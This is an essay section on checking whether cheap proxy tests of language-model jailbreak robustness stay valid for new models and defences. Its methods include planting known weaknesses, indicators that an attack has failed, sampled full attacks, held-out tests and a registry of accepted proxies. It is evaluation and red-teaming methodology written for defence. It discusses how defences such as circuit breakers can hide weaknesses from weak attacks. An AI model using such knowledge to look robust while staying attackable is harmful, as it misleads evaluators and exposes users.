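A score inside the range doesn't guarantee that the proxy is valid either. CLIP had the same ImageNet accuracy as an ordinary ResNet-101, and a model with circuit breakers that answers 1 per cent of plain requests looks like any other cautious model. The training method should therefore count for more than the score. I would treat a model as outside the range, whatever its score, if its training added a defence that acts on internal representations, included the kind of prompt the proxy uses, or applied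 a new standard for what counts as a good answer.

No such list can be complete, as the classifiers with dummy classes showed for RobustBench's admission rules.

### Plant a weakness and see whether the test finds it

A positive control tests the proxy on a close variant of the new model, whereas the two earlier checks concern other models. The evaluator builds the variant with a known weakness and runs the proxy on it. If the proxy misses that weakness, its failure to find one in the new model is little evidence that the model has none.

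In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) showed how to check whether an attack on an image classifier can find adversarial images that are known to exist. For each test image, they made many slightly altered copies, some well inside the permitted limit on changes and a few exactly at the limit. They then replaced the classifier's last layer with a new one trained to tell the two sets apart, keeping the other layers unchanged, and skipped any image for which it couldn't do so perfectly. Every copy at the limit is now an adversarial image, because the attacker may use it and the new classifier puts it in a different class from the original. An attack that finds no adversarial image has therefore failed where success was possible.

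The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They applied the test to 13 published defences, all of which later turned out to be much weaker than reported. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of them.

Nobody had yet broken two of those 11 defences. The attack used to evaluate one of them scored 0.04 because a programming mistake let some of the model's internal statistics change during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15 per cent to 1 per cent or less. The other defence used a detector to reject adversarial images, but the original attack did not account for the detector. An attack that did cut the defence's accuracy from 99 per cent to below 12 per cent.

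If the planted weakness is too easy to find, even a poor attack passes, and if it is too hard, a good attack may fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds nearly every time. The evaluator then gives random guessing about the same number of tries. If guessing does nearly as well, the attack passed only because the test was easy. The test missed one of the two flawed evaluations for this reason, since random guessing succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time.

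The other passed the test because of a mistake the test could not detect. The attack worked properly, but the evaluators had set it to push the model away from its own answer rather than away from the correct one. When the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes changed its answer to the correct one. The planted classifier always classifies the original image correctly, so this problem did not arise in the test.

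The test suits classifiers with an ordinary last layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues say that unusual defences need their own versions. To build one for a language model, a developer could choose a harmless subject, train a copy of the model to treat it as forbidden under the new defence, and deliberately leave a way around that defence. The developer would repeat this with different workarounds and count how many the proxy found.

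The number of planted weaknesses the proxy finds also shows how strongly a clean result supports safety. The fraction found estimates what Kaur calls q₁, the chance that the test draws harmful output from an unsafe model. If the proxy never raises a false alarm, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by ten when the proxy finds 18 of 20 planted weaknesses, but by only about 1.1 when it finds 2 of 20.

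These figures apply only to weaknesses like the planted ones. A proxy that finds crude weaknesses may miss better-disguised ones, as the blue team did in the auditing game. An attack can also pass the positive control even though it is too strong to serve as a proxy, as the retuned embedding-space attack would. The check therefore also needs a negative control, a model that the target test has shown to be robust and that the proxy should also rate as robust.

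### Look for signs that the attack has failed

Planting a weakness takes some work, but other checks need only the records of an earlier attack or a few extra runs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six signs that a gradient attack isn't working.

| Sign | What the evaluator sees | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation fails | Replace the troublesome step with a smooth one when calculating the gradient |
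| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10 per cent or more, on average, under 100 tiny random alterations | Average over many runs |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial image but returned a later one that doesn't work | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | At least 1 per cent of the total improvement came in the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
| Failed transfer | The attack beats a simplified stand-in for the model but not the model itself | Include the whole defence in the attack |
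| Failure without limits | The attack fails even when it may change the image as much as it likes | Change what the attack tries to optimise |

Checking for the first two signs and the last took only ten images. Pintor and colleagues checked seven published defences for all six signs and found at least one in every original evaluation. Most of these evaluations were already known to be faulty. With the remedies applied, the attacks reduced the defences' accuracy from between 32 and 95 per cent to 9 per cent or less. None of the signs appeared in the evaluations of two models they used as sound examples, one undefended and one adversarially trained.

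"Silent success" was widespread. The standard gradient attack in each of the four most popular libraries returned the last image it tried, even if an earlier one had worked. An evaluator who relied on a well-known library would have had no reason to suspect this.

A warning sign does not prove that a model is weak. Six other classifiers, most with good published results, showed the last sign on between two and all ten of the images. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable but do not report a stronger attack that broke the models. They also warn that an attack that shows none of the signs could still be weaker than some other attack.

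*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) has an older list, which includes checks that carry over more easily to language models. An attack should succeed more often when it is allowed to change the input more, but doubling its number of steps should not raise its success rate. An attacker who knows everything about the model should do at least as well as one who knows little, and if not, the better-informed attack is faulty. The attack should also work on a similar model without the defence.

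A proxy can pass such checks and still be very inaccurate. GCG passed the last check for circuit breakers, since it often worked on ordinary Llama 3, but it did not reveal the weakness that Nasr and colleagues later exploited. The list comes with a warning that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy all of them.

### Run the full test on a random sample

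The most direct check is to run the target test on a few of the requests. Suppose a proxy predicts that attacks will succeed on 5 per cent of a large set of requests. The evaluator picks 100 at random and runs the full attack on them. The proxy predicts success on 4 of the 100, but the attack succeeds on 22. The proxy was 18 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is

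5 + (22 − 4) = 23 per cent.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives the general method, which is closely related to the augmented inverse propensity weighting used in benchmark prediction. The method's confidence intervals are valid even when nobody understands the model that makes the predictions, because the evaluator uses the sample to measure how wrong the predictions are. The evaluator doesn't need to assume anything about how the developer trained the new model.

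In this example, though, nearly all the information comes from the sample of 100 full tests. Those tests alone would have given an estimate of 22 per cent, with a standard error of 4.1 points. If the proxy's 4 predicted successes are all among the 22 real ones, the correction reduces the standard error to 3.8 points, about as much as 16 more full tests would have. If none of them are, the correction raises the standard error to 4.8 points, and ignoring the proxy would have been better.

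*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* deals with this through an adjustable factor λ, which makes the estimate here 22 + λ per cent. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) chooses λ from the data and reports that the result is essentially never worse than using the sample alone or the full correction.

Even a small sample can rule out a large error. If attacks succeeded on 10 per cent of requests, the chance of no success in 29 independent requests would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. An evaluator who sees no successes can therefore rule out a rate of 10 per cent or more with about 95 per cent confidence. The table uses 1,731 seconds per request, the running time of the six-attack campaign.

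| Requests, no successes | Rate ruled out at about 95% confidence | Time for one model | Time for 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% or more | 14 hours | 12 days |
| 59 | 5% or more | 28 hours | 24 days |
| 100 | 3% or more | 48 hours | 40 days |
| 300 | 1% or more | 144 hours | 120 days |

This holds only if the requests are independent. Twenty-nine rewordings of the same question about lock-picking are closer to one request than to 29. A random sample also doesn't test kinds of request missing from the original set, and 29 requests will probably miss a weakness that affects only one request in a hundred.

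The correction moves the estimate towards the result of the full test, including that test's own mistakes. An imprecise judge will bias both the estimate and the full test. If the defence also blocks the attacks in the full test, the corrected estimate will match a misleading result. This would have happened with circuit breakers if the full test had used the automated attacks that Li and colleagues compared with human testers. For a new defence, a small sample of attacks by people, or by programs adapted to the defence, would be a better use of effort than a large sample of standard attacks. If three testers each spent up to half an hour on each request, as in that study, 29 requests would take at most 43.5 hours in total.

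### Keep some tests out of the training loop

Developers often use a proxy to choose between checkpoints, and the winning checkpoint's score is then better than its true performance, even if the proxy is sound. Suppose 20 checkpoints would all answer 5 per cent of plain requests, and the developer tests each one on 300 different requests. By luck alone, the lowest measured rate will be about 2.8 per cent on average. Retesting that checkpoint on new requests would give a rate close to 5 per cent.

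Selecting the checkpoint with the lowest proxy score also favours checkpoints with a quirk that lowers only that score, and testing on fresh requests doesn't correct for this. Training against the proxy can strengthen the quirk without making the model more robust. This probably explains part of the low GCG score of the Mistral model trained on GCG attacks.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against testing a defence only with the attacks used to train it, even if they are the strongest known, because the defence has been tuned against them. The remedy is to hold back at least one test that works differently. Several nearly identical attacks add little. If the developer chose checkpoints by plain prompting, a multi-turn attack would be a better held-out test than another list of plain prompts.

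Keeping a test back requires little computing but some discipline, because each time the developers see the result and change the model in response, the test becomes a little more like part of the training. A separate team or an outside evaluator could hold the test and report only whether the final model passed. They should also record how often the developers asked for a result. A reserved test can still miss what the developers' own tests missed, particularly if the same people designed both.

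### Record where the proxy applies

Medicine has the most developed system for tracking where a proxy is acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists the indirect measurements, called surrogates, that the agency has accepted, or would accept, as the main result of a drug trial. Under US law, a surrogate "known to predict clinical benefit" can support ordinary approval, while one that is only "reasonably likely" to do so can support accelerated approval, after which the agency expects further trials to confirm the benefit.

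According to FDA's *Public Posting of a Comprehensive Surrogate Endpoint Table*, the agency released the first version of the table in July 2018, with 101 entries for adults and 56 for children. To compile it, staff reviewed the minutes of 2,444 meetings with drug developers, among other records. Each entry gives the disease, the patient population, the surrogate, the type of approval and the drug's mechanism of action.

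The FDA lists blood pressure as an acceptable surrogate for patients with hypertension, whatever the drug's mechanism. It lists a reduction in amyloid plaques only for accelerated approval of monoclonal antibodies in patients with early Alzheimer's disease. The FDA still decides case by case whether to accept a listed surrogate, and it warns developers not to assume that a surrogate which suits one programme will suit another.

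The entries for osteoporosis most closely resemble the problem of a new kind of model. For postmenopausal women, a drug has to reduce new spinal fractures. For men, and for patients with osteoporosis caused by steroids, an increase in bone density, the proxy, is enough, but only after the same drug has been shown to prevent fractures in postmenopausal women.

An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer use plain prompting to test a defence on later models once someone had tested it with a full adapted attack on at least one model. The comparison isn't exact, because developers adjust a defence for every model, while a drug stays the same for every patient.

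The FDA updates the table every six months. It removes a surrogate from accelerated approval if later trials fail to show the expected benefit, and leaves out others it no longer considers good enough. AI evaluators could keep a similar record. An entry for plain prompting, based on the study by Beyer and colleagues, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target measure | Success of 727 single-message attack prompts per request |
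| Source models | 33 open chat models from 2024 or earlier, nearly all with under 10 billion parameters |
| Defences covered | Ordinary refusal training, some adversarial training, and circuit breakers from one research group |
| Acceptable use | Ranking models, with at least 50 requests |
| Unacceptable use | Predicting a model's attack success rate, or its resistance to adapted or multi-turn attacks |
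| Validate again if | The developer adds a new defence or changes the refusal policy, the proxy score falls below that of every source model, or a full test contradicts the proxy |

The last row matters most because the developer can observe each of these events. A fixed review date would also help, because attacks improve even when models don't change.

The medical list of accepted proxies has weaknesses that an AI version should avoid. RAPS (2018), a society for people who work in drug regulation, quoted a critic complaining that the cancer entries didn't give the strength of the correlation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* says reviews have found that many supposedly validated surrogates lack sufficient evidence of a link to patients' outcomes. Putting a proxy on an accepted list can make weak evidence look official, so each entry in an AI list should give the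 correlation, the number of independent training methods behind it, and the worst error when one of those methods was held out.

### Do the checks use up the savings?

For a single model, these checks partly defeat the purpose of a proxy, which is to avoid the full test. Testing 100 requests takes a third as long as testing 300, and planting weaknesses also takes staff time.

A developer saves much more time when comparing many versions. Screening 20 versions by plain prompting, then running the six-attack campaign on 100 requests for the chosen one, takes about 50 hours. That is under 2 per cent of the time needed to run the whole campaign on all 20. If the proxy ranks the versions badly, the screening may reject a better one, but the developer won't release the chosen version based on the proxy alone.

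How much a proxy saves also depends on how informative it is. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which is about planning biomedical studies, gives formulas for the number of full measurements needed when cheaper predictions are available. If the predictions are uninformative, the researcher needs as many full measurements as they would without them. The paper also warns that treating predictions as real measurements leads researchers to plan samples that are too small. If a check shows that a proxy is uninformative on a new defence, the check hasn't used up any real savings, because the developer had been saving time by not measuring robustness.

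König and colleagues make a similar point about research on large models, where methods that save computing rely on hidden assumptions. Proxies can still save a great deal of computing when the assumptions hold. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing. But several studies they review found that such predictions hold only if the mix of training data stays the same.

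The objection is strongest when the full test is an attack designed for a particular defence. Most of the work goes into designing the attack, so testing 29 requests may take nearly as much effort as testing 300. For a developer with a single new defence, the sampling check may therefore require nearly as much work as the whole evaluation. If several models use the defence, the developer can reuse the attack, but should first use a planted weakness to confirm that the attack still works on each new model.
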